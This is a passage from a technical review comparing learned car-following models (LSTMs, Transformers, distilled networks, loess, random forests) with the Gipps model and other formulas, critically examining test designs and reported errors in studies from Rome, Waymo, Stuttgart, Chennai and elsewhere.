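A small experiment in Rome compared the two basic designs directly. Colombaroni, Fusco and Isaenko (2021), in *Modeling Car Following with Feed-Forward and Long-Short Term Memory Neural Networks*, put high-precision GPS receivers on cars in ordinary city traffic, with stops at signals and several roundabouts, and recorded positions ten times a second. After correction with a reference station at Sapienza University, the average position error was 2 mm at standstill and between 0.2 and 17 cm in motion. The recordings cover about 8 km and 16 minutes. The researchers trained the networks on the first 60% and validated them on the remaining 40%, a little over six minutes.

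The inputs were the gap, the speed difference and the follower's own speed. The researchers assumed that a driver responds to what happened during a short earlier interval, rather than at a single moment one reaction time ago. They varied the length of the interval from 0.1 to 0.8 s and the lag since it ended from 0.6 to 1.0 s. An interval of 0.4 s, or four readings, worked best for both networks. The feed-forward network therefore received twelve numbers at once. The LSTM had two layers of 16 units.

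| Lag | LSTM, mean absolute speed error | Feed-forward, mean absolute speed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 0.37 m/s | 0.53 m/s |
| 0.7 s | 0.42 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| 0.8 s | 0.48 m/s | 0.61 m/s |
| 0.9 s | 0.48 m/s | 0.58 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 0.50 m/s | 0.62 m/s |

The LSTM was more accurate than the other network at every lag, by about 20% on average and by 30% at 0.6 s. It also followed the peaks in the speed profile more closely. When the researchers trained both networks to predict acceleration instead, the LSTM was again more accurate, with an error of 0.36 m/s² compared with 0.49 m/s² at the shortest lag.

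(The paper also gives an RMSE of 0.22 m/s for the LSTM at 0.6 s. This can't be right, because an RMSE is never smaller than the mean absolute error. The column may contain mean square errors, in which case the RMSE would be about 0.47 m/s.)

It is hard to say how much of the LSTM's advantage comes from its gates, because the LSTM was also at least about ten times as large. The layer sizes imply about 3,400 weights for the LSTM and at most 340 for the feed-forward network. The results also probably rest on very few drivers, since Colombaroni and colleagues describe the extension to multiple pairs as ongoing research.

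Both networks underestimated braking harder than 1 m/s². The researchers suspect that such braking is a more abrupt process than ordinary car-following. The researchers' data processing may have hidden part of the problem, because they replaced each acceleration value with the median of 21 neighbouring readings, a window of about two seconds. This filter largely removes short, hard braking, so the real braking was probably harder than the filtered values that the networks underestimated.

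Colombaroni and colleagues cite Gipps's paper but did not calibrate his model, or any other classical formula, on the Rome data. The error of 0.37 m/s is therefore evidence that an LSTM can beat a smaller feed-forward network in city traffic, but not that either network beats the Gipps model.

### Predicting a whole stretch of driving

The networks described so far predict one moment at a time, so predicting a longer stretch of driving requires a closed-loop simulation, in which errors can build up. A sequence-to-sequence model instead uses an encoder to condense the recent past into a set of numbers and a decoder to turn these into a series of future speeds.

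Zhu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TransFollower*, built such a model from Transformer layers, the type of network behind today's language models. A Transformer has no cell that it updates step by step. It compares all moments with each other at once through a mechanism called attention. For each moment the network computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that moment i gives to moment j is

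α_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d),

where d is the length of the lists and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The result for moment i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

TransFollower takes in four seconds of gap, speed and speed difference, and predicts the follower's speed for the next eleven seconds in one pass. Because it doesn't reuse its own predictions, errors can't compound in the usual way. But the decoder also needs the leader's speed for all eleven seconds, which is available in a simulation but not to a car on the road. The network can also use leader speeds from after the moment it is predicting, and the researchers' attention plots show that it sometimes does. They present this as a benefit, although no human follower had that information.

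Zhu and colleagues trained TransFollower on about 79,000 car-following events from 60 drivers in Shanghai and tested it on almost 17,000 others. They measured error as the mean square error of the gap plus that of the speed. TransFollower scored 8.07, the IDM 22.5, an LSTM encoder and decoder 31.8, and a plain network (an MLP) 50.6. The plain network received only the decoder's inputs, which don't include the gap, so its result is weak evidence about MLPs in general. The LSTM had the same inputs as TransFollower, but its error was still higher than that of the IDM, a formula with five parameters. *When Context Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper that reviews this literature, says studies have "consistently demonstrated" the superiority of LSTMs and their relatives over classical models, but the Shanghai result is a clear exception. The paper also stresses that such networks can output a range of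 likely outcomes instead of a single speed, which suits drivers who don't always respond the same way.

### Designs of 2025 and 2026

One recent approach labels what the driver is doing before predicting the next move. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity*, distinguish six regimes, such as accelerating behind a leader, standing behind one and cruising freely. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is similar to an LSTM but simpler, estimates the current regime from the last second of driving. An LSTM then uses this label along with the usual readings to predict acceleration. Training begins with one-step prediction from recorded inputs and switches to closed loop once the error is small enough, so that the network also learns from the situations its own mistakes create. On a freeway lane held out of training,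 the spacing RMSE was 4.4 m, against 5.1 m for a plain LSTM and 6.6 m for the IDM. At low speeds, the plain LSTM predicted the spacing slightly better.

Another approach starts from a network already trained on other data. Zeng and Yan (2025), in *Explore the Use of Time Series Foundation Model for Car-Following Behavior Analysis*, used Chronos, a model that Amazon trained on a large collection of time series, to forecast the acceleration of a car on ACC. The RMSE was 0.60 m/s² without further training and 0.53 m/s² after fine-tuning, compared with 0.80 m/s² for the IDM. The recorded accelerations have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.6 m/s², so always forecasting zero acceleration would also give an RMSE of about 0.6 m/s². Before fine-tuning, Chronos was therefore about as accurate as a constant forecast of zero, and the IDM was less accurate.

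*FollowGen* (2024) uses a diffusion model, a method from image generation, to turn random noise into a plausible trajectory in many small steps. *A phase-aware AI car-following model for electric vehicles with adaptive cruise control* (2025) adds attention to a sequence network and trains it on acceleration, spacing and stability together. *Calibration and Evaluation of Car-Following Models for Autonomous Shuttles* (2026) applies feed-forward, convolutional, LSTM and Transformer networks to automated shuttles and runs all four in closed loop behind the recorded leader. This is a harder test than the one in Rome.

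### Training a small network to copy a large one

Large networks need more computing power than a car's electronics may have to spare. Distillation is a way to get some of their accuracy from a small network. Researchers first train a large network, the teacher, and then train a small one, the student, to match both the recorded data and the teacher's predictions. Adewale and colleagues use their LSTM as the teacher and their MLP as the student, and minimize

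L = α × (1/N) Σ(y_observed − y_student)² + (1 − α) × (1/N) Σ(y_teacher − y_student)².

With α = 1 this is ordinary training, and with α = 0 the student only imitates the teacher. Suppose the follower's recorded speed is 14.0 m/s, the teacher predicts 14.4 and the student predicts 15.0. With α = 0.5, the loss is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68. The loss is smallest when the student predicts α × 14.0 + (1 − α) × 14.4, or 14.2 m/s, which is where its derivative is zero. This distillation is therefore equivalent to ordinary training on a weighted average of the recorded data and the teacher's output.

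The blend can help because the teacher's predictions usually contain less measurement noise and fewer one-off quirks than the recordings. But it can't give the student a memory. If the student receives only the present readings, as the formula in the paper implies, it can at best learn the teacher's average prediction for those readings. Adewale and colleagues tried nine values of α and got the lowest error at 0.5. That error was between those of the teacher and the ordinary MLP.

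The teacher can also be a language model. *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* uses DeepSeek V2.5, which is far too slow to control a car directly. The researchers generated 10,000 combinations of speed, spacing and speed difference, prompted the model five times for a sensible acceleration in each, and kept the majority answer. The vote removes some errors. In one case, a single run miscalculated the time-to-collision and gave a braking rate of 5 m/s², while the other four gave an acceleration of 1 m/s². The researchers then trained a small network without memory on these answers alone, which corresponds to α = 0.

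### No stopping rule, no limits, no dials

Unlike the Gipps model, an ordinary network does not compare two stopping distances at every step. Once the speeds match, the toy network from earlier does not slow down to widen a gap of 20 m or more, even at 30 m/s, where the Gipps model with a reaction time of 1 s and equal braking rates keeps 45 m plus the standstill margin. A trained network will usually keep a longer gap at high speed, but only because the recorded drivers did. This can lead to collisions. *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm* reports that in closed-loop simulations on three freeway datasets, plain networks trained on a single dataset caused between 127 and 249 collisions, while the IDM caused none.

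A similar contrast appears at traffic lights. *Driver Behavior Estimation at Signalized Intersections Using a Physics-Constrained Decision-Conditioned Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) compares several models of how drivers approach a signal. A constant-braking rule always stopped the car in the target zone, because its formula guarantees this. The four more flexible models did so in 90 to 98% of cases, although the Transformers among them matched the drivers' actual trajectories much better.

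An ordinary network also has no limit on acceleration or braking. If the toy follower is doing 30 m/s and a stationary car appears 10 m ahead, the network predicts a speed of 17.2 m/s one second later. That requires braking at 12.8 m/s², which is more than a normal car can manage on a dry road. (The Gipps formula doesn't limit braking either, but it does cap acceleration at a.) Nothing guarantees that the network will accelerate more when the gap is larger, all else being equal. Designers have to add such constraints themselves, either to the training or to the output.

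A modeller can make drivers in the Gipps model more cautious by raising their reaction time or lowering their desired speed. No single weight in a neural network represents caution, so the modeller would have to find recordings of cautious drivers and retrain the network on them.

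## Which model predicts the speeds of real followers better?

In published tests that include both, learned models usually predict a follower's speed more accurately than the Gipps model. But there are few such tests, and most are small or give few details about how the researchers fitted the Gipps model. In the one test that covers self-driving cars, Adewale and colleagues trained and tested their networks on about 1,500 Waymo pairs, predicting each follower's speed one second ahead.

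### The networks on the full Waymo data

Adewale and colleagues used 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The LSTM had an RMSE of 0.585 and the MLP 0.899, presumably in m/s, the unit they use for speed elsewhere. The best distilled network, a small MLP trained partly to copy the LSTM, had an RMSE of 0.611, 4% higher than the LSTM's and 32% lower than the ordinary MLP's.

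Pairs of human drivers make up 69% of the data, so these totals mostly reflect those pairs. For every type of pair, the LSTM had the lowest error and the MLP the highest. The MLP's error was largest for Waymo cars following humans.

The distilled network's result depends heavily on α, the weight that training gives to the recorded speeds as opposed to the LSTM's predictions:

| α | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
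|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 1.394 | 0.945 | 0.777 | 0.768 | 0.611 | 0.733 | 0.950 | 0.785 | 0.991 |

As α changes, the error jumps from 0.733 to 0.950, drops to 0.785 and rises again to 0.991. If only α were affecting the error, it should change smoothly. At α = 0.9, training is almost the same as for an ordinary MLP, so the error should be close to the MLP's 0.899, but it is about 0.09 higher. These differences are most likely due to chance, because training starts from random weights and two runs of the same network can produce different errors.

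Distillation probably helps at moderate values of α. The four neighbouring settings from 0.3 to 0.6 all beat the ordinary MLP, which is unlikely to be pure luck. However, four of the nine distilled networks did worse than the MLP, and the average of all nine, 0.884, is hardly an improvement. The lowest figure, 0.611, probably overstates the benefit because it is the best of nine noisy results. Repeating each run would settle this. Adewale's group reports one result per setting, whereas Lucente and colleagues trained each of their networks 25 times.

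Adewale and colleagues also measured an unexpected processor load for the distilled MLP, between those of the ordinary MLP and the LSTM. Distillation changes the values of a network's weights but not their number, so a distilled MLP should need exactly as much computing power as an ordinary MLP of the same size. Either the measurement was noisy, or the distilled network differed from the ordinary one in some way that they don't describe. If it also received more inputs, some of its advantage would come from those.

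### Six pairs with the Gipps model

None of these totals include the Gipps model. The researchers compared it with the networks on only six vehicle pairs, two of each type. The table shows the RMSE of the predicted speed.

| Pair | Type (follower first) | Gipps | Distilled network | LSTM | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AV-HDV | 0.985 | 1.258 | 0.819 | 0.842 |
| 2 | AV-HDV | 1.845 | 0.303 | 0.469 | 1.086 |
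| 3 | HDV-AV | 0.883 | 0.137 | 0.242 | 0.984 |
| 4 | HDV-AV | 1.060 | 0.408 | 0.244 | 0.791 |
| 5 | HDV-HDV | 0.369 | 0.104 | 0.509 | 0.175 |
| 6 | HDV-HDV | 1.061 | 0.200 | 0.607 | 0.950 |
| Mean | | 1.034 | 0.402 | 0.482 | 0.805 |

The distilled network's mean error is about 60% lower than the Gipps model's, the LSTM's is about 50% lower, and the MLP's is 22% lower. Leaving out any single vehicle pair does not change the order of the four means.

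Still, the Gipps model is more accurate in 3 of the 18 comparisons. It beats the distilled network on pair 1, the MLP on pair 3 and the LSTM on pair 5, but by only 0.10 to 0.27 m/s. Its largest loss, to the distilled network on pair 2, is by 1.54 m/s. Pair 2 also accounts for more than half of the MLP's total lead over Gipps.

Adewale and colleagues write that the distilled network generally matches or outperforms the other models, "particularly in complex scenarios". They don't define a complex scenario, but elsewhere they attribute the MLP's trouble with AV-HDV pairs to the complexity of the interaction between automated cars and humans. The general claim fits the table, since the distilled network has the lowest error on four of the six pairs. The evidence for complex scenarios is mixed, because the distilled network is the best of the four models on one of the two AV-HDV pairs (pair 2)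 and the worst on the other (pair 1). Its error on pair 1 is 1.258, the highest of any network on any pair and about 50% higher than that of the ordinary MLP, which distillation is supposed to improve.

### What six pairs can't show

Each Waymo scene lasts 20 seconds, so six pairs contain at most two minutes of driving. That is too little to estimate how large the networks' advantage is for any type of pair.

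The six pairs are also weak evidence that the advantage exists at all. Each network beats Gipps on five of them. If a network and Gipps were equally good and each had an even chance of winning each pair, the network would win at least five of six about 11% of the time. A signed-rank test, which also accounts for the size of the wins, gives a probability of 3 to 5%. Multiplying the three networks' probabilities to get a smaller one would be invalid, because all three networks learned from the same data and the distilled network partly copied the LSTM.

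These calculations assume that the six pairs are a random sample, but the researchers do not report how they chose them. The pairs may not be typical, since the distilled network beats the LSTM on four of the six and has a lower mean error, while on the full data the LSTM is more accurate for every type of pair. The difference between Gipps and the LSTM is much larger than that between the two networks, so it is less likely to result from the choice of pairs, but only a test on all the held-out pairs could confirm this.

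### The missing calibration

A more serious problem is that Adewale and colleagues do not say whether or how they calibrated the Gipps model. They report the networks' layers, learning rates and batch sizes, but none of the Gipps model's parameters.

The parameter values used in the Gipps model could easily matter as much as the choice of model. Suppose both cars drive at 10 m/s with a gap of 15 m after subtracting the standstill margin, and the real follower holds its speed. With a reaction time τ of 1 s and both braking rates at 3 m/s², the Gipps model predicts this exactly. If τ is set to 0.8 s, the gap is longer than the model requires, so it predicts that the follower will speed up to 10.7 m/s by the next step. An error of 0.2 s in τ thus produces a speed error of 0.7 m/s, slightly more than the average difference between Gipps and the distilled network in the table.

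The researchers also don't say whether they tested the Gipps model and the networks on the same task. The networks predict one second ahead, while the Gipps model predicts one reaction time ahead, which was two thirds of a second in the 1981 paper. If the researchers fed the Gipps model its own earlier outputs but gave the networks the recorded state each time, the Gipps model's task would have been much harder. They did not include a baseline persistence forecast, which predicts no change in speed.

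Even a well-fitted Gipps model might not have been the most accurate, because the LSTM has memory, an advantage that no choice of Gipps parameters can remove. The MLP, like the Gipps model, has no memory, and its lead of 0.23 m/s over Gipps is small enough that calibrating Gipps properly could plausibly erase it.

### What a higher time-to-collision means

Adewale and colleagues also compared the minimum time-to-collision (TTC) of the three networks, but not of the Gipps model. The distilled network had the highest minimum for every type of pair, and they conclude that it "better prevents collisions".

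The formula in the paper describes a prediction from the recorded gap and speeds. If the researchers used it that way, the networks did not control the cars and could not have affected what happened on the road, and the TTC depends on the recorded gap and the predicted speed. Suppose a real follower is 10 m behind its leader and closing at 4 m/s, so the TTC is 2.5 s. A network that predicts a speed 1.5 m/s too low gives a closing speed of 2.5 m/s and a TTC of 4 s, so it looks safer only because it mispredicted the driver's speed.

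For a model that is meant to predict real drivers, the best minimum TTC is the recorded one, not the highest one. A car that relied on a model like this to anticipate the vehicle behind it would underestimate how closely some people follow. A higher minimum is good news only for a model that controls a car, and then the test has to let the gap change in response to the model's own speeds. (The minimum is also a fragile statistic, since one unusual moment out of thousands can decide it.)

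### One driver in Stuttgart

Panwai and Dia (2007), in *Neural Agent Car-Following Models*, reported that neural networks outperformed both the Gipps model and psychophysical models, which assume that drivers react only when a change is large enough to notice. They also found that the networks stayed stable after mild and severe traffic disturbances.

A 2005 conference paper by Panwai and Dia describes an earlier version of the work in detail. The data came from one instrumented car in stop-and-go traffic on a single lane in Stuttgart, recorded every 0.1 s for 300 s. The networks predicted the follower's speed from the leader's speed and the distance between the two cars. The researchers randomly chose 2,100 of the 3,000 readings for training and testing and kept the other 900 for validation. They then connected each network to the traffic simulator Aimsun and, in a closed-loop simulation,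 used it to control a car following the recorded leader for the full 300 s.

Two measures were used to score the simulated distance to the leader. The first is the root mean square error. The second, called the error metric, uses the squared logarithm of the ratio between simulated and recorded distance, so a 2 m error counts for more at 5 m than at 50 m.

| Model | Error metric | Root mean square error |
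|---|---|---|
| Gipps-based model in Aimsun | 2.55 | 4.99 |
| Back-propagation network (an MLP) | 2.03 | 4.14 |
| Fuzzy ARTMAP network | 2.20 | 4.86 |
| Radial basis function network, version 1 | 7.95 | 40.16 |
| Radial basis function network, version 2 | 8.43 | 40.76 |

The MLP's root mean square error was 17% lower than the Gipps-based model's. The fuzzy ARTMAP network, which sorts driving situations into categories, was only 3% better than the Gipps-based model, and its speed oscillated so much that the researchers called it unrealistic. The two radial basis function networks, whose units each respond to one region of the inputs, had about eight times the error of the Gipps-based model.

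The two failures were hard to foresee from the validation data. All four networks classified more than 96% of the held-out readings correctly. The radial basis function networks matched observed speeds somewhat less well (R² of about 0.80, compared with 0.95 or more for the other two), but nothing in these results suggested the eightfold difference that appeared once the networks' errors carried over into their later predictions.

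The evidence that the MLP outperforms Gipps is weaker than it first appears. The researchers tested the networks on the same five minutes of driving that supplied the training readings, and each held-out reading is nearly identical to its neighbours a tenth of a second away. The Gipps result comes from the researchers' earlier comparison of simulators, and the 2005 paper does not give the Gipps parameters. Gipps was still the strongest classical model available for comparison. In the earlier study, its error metric on this recording was 2.55, compared with 4.50 to 4.78 for the models in the simulators VISSIM and PARAMICS. When the researchers simulated whole streams of traffic, the MLP and Gipps performed about equally well. Both gave a maximum density of about 180 vehicles per km, slightly above the observed 170.

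### Local regression in Naples and Chennai

Locally weighted regression, or loess, is a learned model that doesn't use a neural network. *Towards data-driven car-following models* (Papathanasopoulou and Antoniou, 2015) applied it to the four-car recordings from Naples. For each new situation, loess finds the most similar recorded situations and fits a simple formula to them alone, giving the closest matches the most weight. A common weight is (1 − u³)³, where u is the distance from the new situation to the recorded one, divided by the distance to the farthest one used. A recorded situation half as far away as the farthest gets a weight of 0.67, and the farthest gets zero.

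Unlike Adewale's group, Papathanasopoulou and Antoniou state that they calibrated the Gipps model on the same data. They cautiously concluded that data-driven models "could be a promising research direction". Data from four cars driven in one city could hardly support a stronger conclusion.

A later, much larger test compared loess with the Gipps model on a six-lane bridge in Chennai, India, where cars, trucks, motorcycles and auto-rickshaws share the road without keeping to lanes. The task was to predict each follower's speed half a second ahead from its own speed, the leader's speed and the distance between them. One 15-minute recording with 1,511 pairs was used for fitting, and the next 15 minutes, with 1,488 pairs, for testing. The error was 12% of the average speed for loess and 19% for the Gipps model.

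This is the fairest of the direct comparisons in several respects. Both models had the same inputs, were fitted to the first recording, and were tested on about 46,000 new observations. Fitting the Gipps model to three random samples of 5,000 observations gave similar parameters, so its fit was probably not a fluke. The error of loess was more than a third lower than that of the Gipps model.

But Chennai's traffic is a difficult test for the Gipps model, which assumes that the follower must be able to stop behind its leader. In 45% of the observations, less than half of the follower's width was in line with the vehicle ahead, so many followers could have swerved past instead of stopping. Of all the formula's parameters, the braking rate changed most in calibration from its value in ordinary traffic. The formula also used one set of parameters for all vehicles, including trucks and motorcycles,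 whereas loess could pick up some of the differences between vehicles from their speeds and distances. The gap between the models would probably be smaller on an orderly road.

The highD dataset, recorded by drones over German highways, provides a more orderly test. Random forests, boosted decision trees and linear regression outperformed calibrated Gipps and Krauss models on unseen data there. However, the learned models received information about two vehicles ahead instead of one. A driver who sees brake lights two cars ahead can slow down before the immediate leader does, and the Gipps formula has no input for that. The result therefore combines the benefits of learning and extra information, and a formula extended to two leaders might narrow the difference.

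### Shuttles and electric cars

Most comparisons from 2025 and 2026 leave out the Gipps model and use other formulas as their baseline, usually the IDM. They can show whether learned models beat classical ones in general, but not how well the Gipps model would have done.

*Calibration and Evaluation of Car-Following Models for Autonomous Shuttles* tested eight learned models against two classical ones, the IDM and a formula for adaptive cruise control (ACC). The data came from driverless shuttles following human-driven cars in Lake Nona, Orlando, Florida. About 4,000 s of driving remained after cleaning, and a quarter of it, about 17 minutes, was used for testing. A genetic algorithm calibrated the two classical models. All ten models then predicted the shuttle's acceleration one second at a time and ran in closed loop behind the recorded leader.

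XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it, performed best overall. An MLP came second, and the IDM and a support vector machine, also a learned model, came last. The ranking changed with the measure. The IDM had low errors in acceleration but oscillated too much. The LSTM tracked position well, but its acceleration was unstable.

The overall ranking averages many measures of error, stability and similarity, after converting each to a Z-score, its distance from the average of the models in standard deviations. This makes different units comparable, but the final score doesn't give an error in m/s, and adding or removing a model would change the other models' scores. The learned models also received the follower's acceleration one second earlier, which the IDM's formula doesn't use. This information is valuable for predicting what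 a shuttle will do next when it speeds up and slows down gently.

Uddin, Shakib and Bhadani (2025), in *Modeling Electric Vehicle Car-Following Behavior*, report a much larger difference between models. They used recordings of a Hyundai Ioniq 5 on ACC following a Toyota Camry, whose driver kept to a set speed profile. For the ACC's long-gap setting, they report an RMSE of 0.0016 m for a random forest (an average of many decision trees), 2.67 m for the best classical formula and 208 m for the IDM.

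These numbers measure different things. The formulas' errors come from simulating the gap over a whole stretch of driving, while the random forest learned to predict acceleration from the recorded state. An error of 1.6 mm is also about sixty times smaller than the 10 cm accuracy of the satellite receivers, so it can't show how well any model predicts the real gap. Uddin and colleagues also report an acceleration error of about 0.68 m/s² and an R² of 0.996 for the random forest. Together these imply that the car's acceleration had a standard deviation of nearly 11 m/s², which is impossible for a normal car because it exceeds the deceleration in an emergency stop on a dry road.

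The IDM's very large error comes from one badly chosen parameter rather than the formula. The version calibrated for the long gap has a desired speed of 20 m/s, but the leader drove at 60 mph (26.8 m/s) in the fastest runs. An IDM follower doesn't exceed its desired speed, so it would fall almost 7 m further behind every second, or about 200 m in half a minute.

The same study contains, apparently by accident, a direct measurement of how much calibration matters. Two of its classical models, called OVRV and CACC, are the same formula with the letters changed. In both,

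acceleration = k₁ × (leader's speed − follower's speed) + k₂ × (gap − s₀ − T × follower's speed),

where s₀ is a minimum distance, T is a time gap, and k₁ and k₂ set the strength of the two responses. With perfect calibration they would have identical errors. Uddin and colleagues found errors of 5.13, 4.06 and 4.18 m for OVRV at the three gap settings, and 3.06, 2.67 and 2.88 m for CACC. One formula on one dataset thus did 31 to 40% better or worse depending on where the search for parameters happened to stop. That is larger than the MLP's lead over Gipps in the six-pair table, or the MLP's lead in Stuttgart.

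*A phase-aware AI car-following model for electric vehicles with adaptive cruise control* reports less extreme results for similar cars. Its classical baselines are the IDM and OVRV, and the five models it compares have speed errors of 0.25 to 0.57 m/s. A hybrid model that includes the OVRV formula matched the recorded speeds most closely.

Learned models also differ greatly in accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues chose a baseline, the LSTM had a median prediction loss of 12.7, a gated recurrent unit 179 and a simple recurrent network 197, although all three are recurrent networks and had the same data. A study that chose one of the other two instead of the LSTM to represent learned models could have reached a very different conclusion about them.

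### Two tests from October 2026

The newest work shows that formulas are improving too. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data*, had an AI agent propose car-following formulas, test them on recorded driving, examine where they failed and revise them. With s for the gap, v for the follower's speed and Δv for the leader's speed minus the follower's, the result was

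a = λ [v₀(s − s₀) / (s − s₀ + v₀T) − v] + k (v/s)(1 + s₀/s) Δv.

The first part moves the follower's speed toward one that suits the gap. The second makes the follower respond to the difference between its speed and the leader's, more strongly when the follower is fast and close. The model has five parameters: a desired speed v₀, a standstill distance s₀, a time gap T, and the strengths λ and k. With the values fitted to the Waymo data, a follower driving at 15 m/s, 20 m behind a leader driving at 13 m/s, brakes at about 2.5 m/s².

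Xu and colleagues compared this formula with seven classical models and four formulas from earlier AI-assisted searches, all in closed loop. When they calibrated every model separately for each recorded trajectory, the new formula's gap error was lower than the best competitor's by 9% on driving data from Shanghai, 8% on NGSIM freeway data and 22% on Waymo data. Because each model was tested on the same trajectory it was fitted to, these percentages measure how flexible a formula is, not how well it predicts an unknown driver. The test included no neural network.

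The researchers also calibrated each model once for a whole dataset, using the same parameters for every driver. They conclude that under some conditions the differences between drivers affect accuracy more than the choice of formula does. The LSTM may therefore also have succeeded on the Waymo pairs because it can adapt to each driver's style. Fitting the Gipps model to each driver would make the comparison more even, but it requires a recording of that driver. An automated car has no such recording when it encounters an unfamiliar driver, so the LSTM's ability to adapt is an advantage there.

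Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tested a fitted Gipps model in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*. They wanted simulated human drivers for training an automated car. They used 40 of the 60 highD recordings to fit the Gipps, Krauss and IDM formulas and to train three networks: an MLP, a network that outputs a range of possible actions, and an attention-based network. Each model then drove on a simulated three-lane highway. A separate rule handled lane changes for the formulas, whereas the networks controlled the steering directly and received data on up to seven surrounding vehicles.

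The crash rate was zero for Gipps and Krauss and 0.06% for the IDM, but 63%, 49% and 45% for the three networks. The MLP also drove off the road in 75% of cases. The networks had to steer as well, so these figures are weak evidence of how well they would follow a car within one lane.

However, the MLP resembled human drivers most closely by one measure, which also rated random driving as closer to human driving than the Gipps model. The researchers compared how often each speed, acceleration, distance and speed difference occurred in the simulation and in the real recordings. They scored the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The MLP scored 0.03 and the Gipps model 0.23. Two control models that accelerate and steer at random scored 0.05 and 0.06, even though they crashed more than 90% of the time.

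## How much of the measured advantage comes from the test?

The design of a test can change a model's error by a factor of ten or more, which is much larger than the usual difference between a neural network and a formula. The error depends on how far ahead the model has to predict, whether its errors carry forward from one step to the next, which quantity the researchers fitted it to, and which drivers' data they used.

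### Predicting that nothing changes

The persistence forecast predicts that the follower's speed will stay the same. It uses no information about the leader, so a useful car-following model should beat it, but this is difficult over a short horizon. When a car accelerates at a steady 0.5 m/s², the forecast is off by only 0.05 m/s after 0.1 s, and by 0.5 m/s after 1 s. A network that predicts speed 0.1 s ahead with an error of 0.05 m/s may therefore have learned nothing about following.

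Persistence predicts that speed will not change, so its error one second ahead is the change in speed during that second. Its RMSE on a dataset is therefore the root mean square of the followers' accelerations, averaged over each second. This provides a check on published results that lack the baseline. The MLP that Adewale and colleagues trained on Waymo data had an RMSE of 0.899 m/s one second ahead, so it beat persistence only if the root mean square acceleration was above about 0.9 m/s², which is brisk for mostly slow urban traffic. In the Rome experiment, the feed-forward network had a mean absolute error of 0.53 m/s at a lag of 0.6 s, so it beat persistence only if the cars' average acceleration or braking was above about 0.88 m/s². The LSTMs in both studies had smaller errors and needed less acceleration to beat persistence, but it is not obvious that they beat it by much.

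Persistence, which assumes that the follower holds its starting speed, fails badly over long horizons. Abassi, Bouazzouni and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, searched for car-following equations in the NGSIM freeway data and simulated 100 vehicles kept out of the search. Under persistence, the follower's speed was wrong by 9.5 m/s on average after 10 s, and the follower hit its leader in 34% of runs.

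In the same paper, Abassi and colleagues warn that high autocorrelation can inflate the accuracy of sequence models such as LSTMs even when the models have no real ability to predict new drivers. Autocorrelation measures how closely a series resembles a copy of itself shifted by some number of steps, where 1 means that the two match perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Abassi and colleagues report 0.934 for a shift of one step (0.1 s), calculated from the errors that their own equation left on smoothed data, not from the speeds themselves.

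Smoothing explains nearly all of the measured advantage. The researchers replaced each reading with the mean of 15 consecutive readings, so neighbouring means share 14 of their 15 readings. Smoothing random numbers this way gives them an autocorrelation of 14/15, or 0.933. A forecast based only on the last value can then explain the square of that, or 87%, of the variance in the next one. Means one second apart share only 5 readings, so for random numbers the correlation falls to 5/15 and the same forecast explains only 11%. Much of the accuracy that comes from smoothing therefore disappears if the model has to predict a full second ahead.

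### Errors that add up and errors that cancel

A steady speed error of 0.1 m/s makes the gap wrong by 3 m after 30 s. If the error instead alternates between 0.1 m/s too fast and 0.1 m/s too slow at each 0.1-second step, it cancels out and the gap is never wrong by more than 1 cm. The speed RMSE is 0.1 m/s in both cases. Acceleration errors accumulate twice, first into speed and then into the gap, so a steady error of 0.1 m/s² makes the speed wrong by 3 m/s and the gap wrong by 45 m after 30 s.

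Real models show the same pattern. Shahid and Fleming tested five versions of a Gaussian process, a learned model described below. All five predicted the next step well, but only three usually stayed accurate when their predictions were fed back in as inputs. Shahid and Fleming also cite an earlier Gaussian-process study with a mean square error of 0.055 for acceleration and 81.6 for the gap, which correspond to typical errors of 0.24 m/s² and 9 m. One equation from the *NOVA* search explained about 31% of the variance in held-out drivers' accelerations, while the IDM predicted them worse than a constant would. Yet the equation crashed in 44.5% of closed-loop runs, and the IDM almost never did.

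The same arithmetic matters when researchers fit a model in closed loop. If e_k is the speed error at step k, the gap error after k steps is the time step Δt multiplied by the sum of all speed errors so far (with the sign reversed). Over N steps, the squared gap errors add up to

Δt² × [Σ_k (N − k + 1) e_k² + 2 Σ_(k<i) (N − i + 1) e_k e_i].

The first sum gives early errors more weight, because they affect the gap for longer. The second is positive when the errors mostly have the same sign and negative when they mostly alternate. For example, over three one-second steps, speed errors of 1, 1 and 1 m/s give gap errors of 1, 2 and 3 m, whose squares add up to 14. Speed errors of 1, −1 and 1 m/s give gap errors of 1, 0 and 1 m, whose squares add up to 2, although the squared speed errors add up to 3 in both cases.

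Punzo and Montanino (2016), as summarized by Shahid and Fleming, concluded that a model fitted to speed can have almost any gap error, because very different gap errors can go with the same speed error. They also concluded that a model fitted to the gap is not quite optimal in speed, but its speed error is limited. For example, if its gap is never wrong by more than 1 m in either direction, its average speed error over any ten seconds is at most 0.2 m/s.

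Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, had already fitted only the gap for this reason. But *Calibrating microscopic car following models for adaptive cruise control vehicles* (2020) notes that many recent studies, especially of ACC, still fit speed.

### One network with three very different scores

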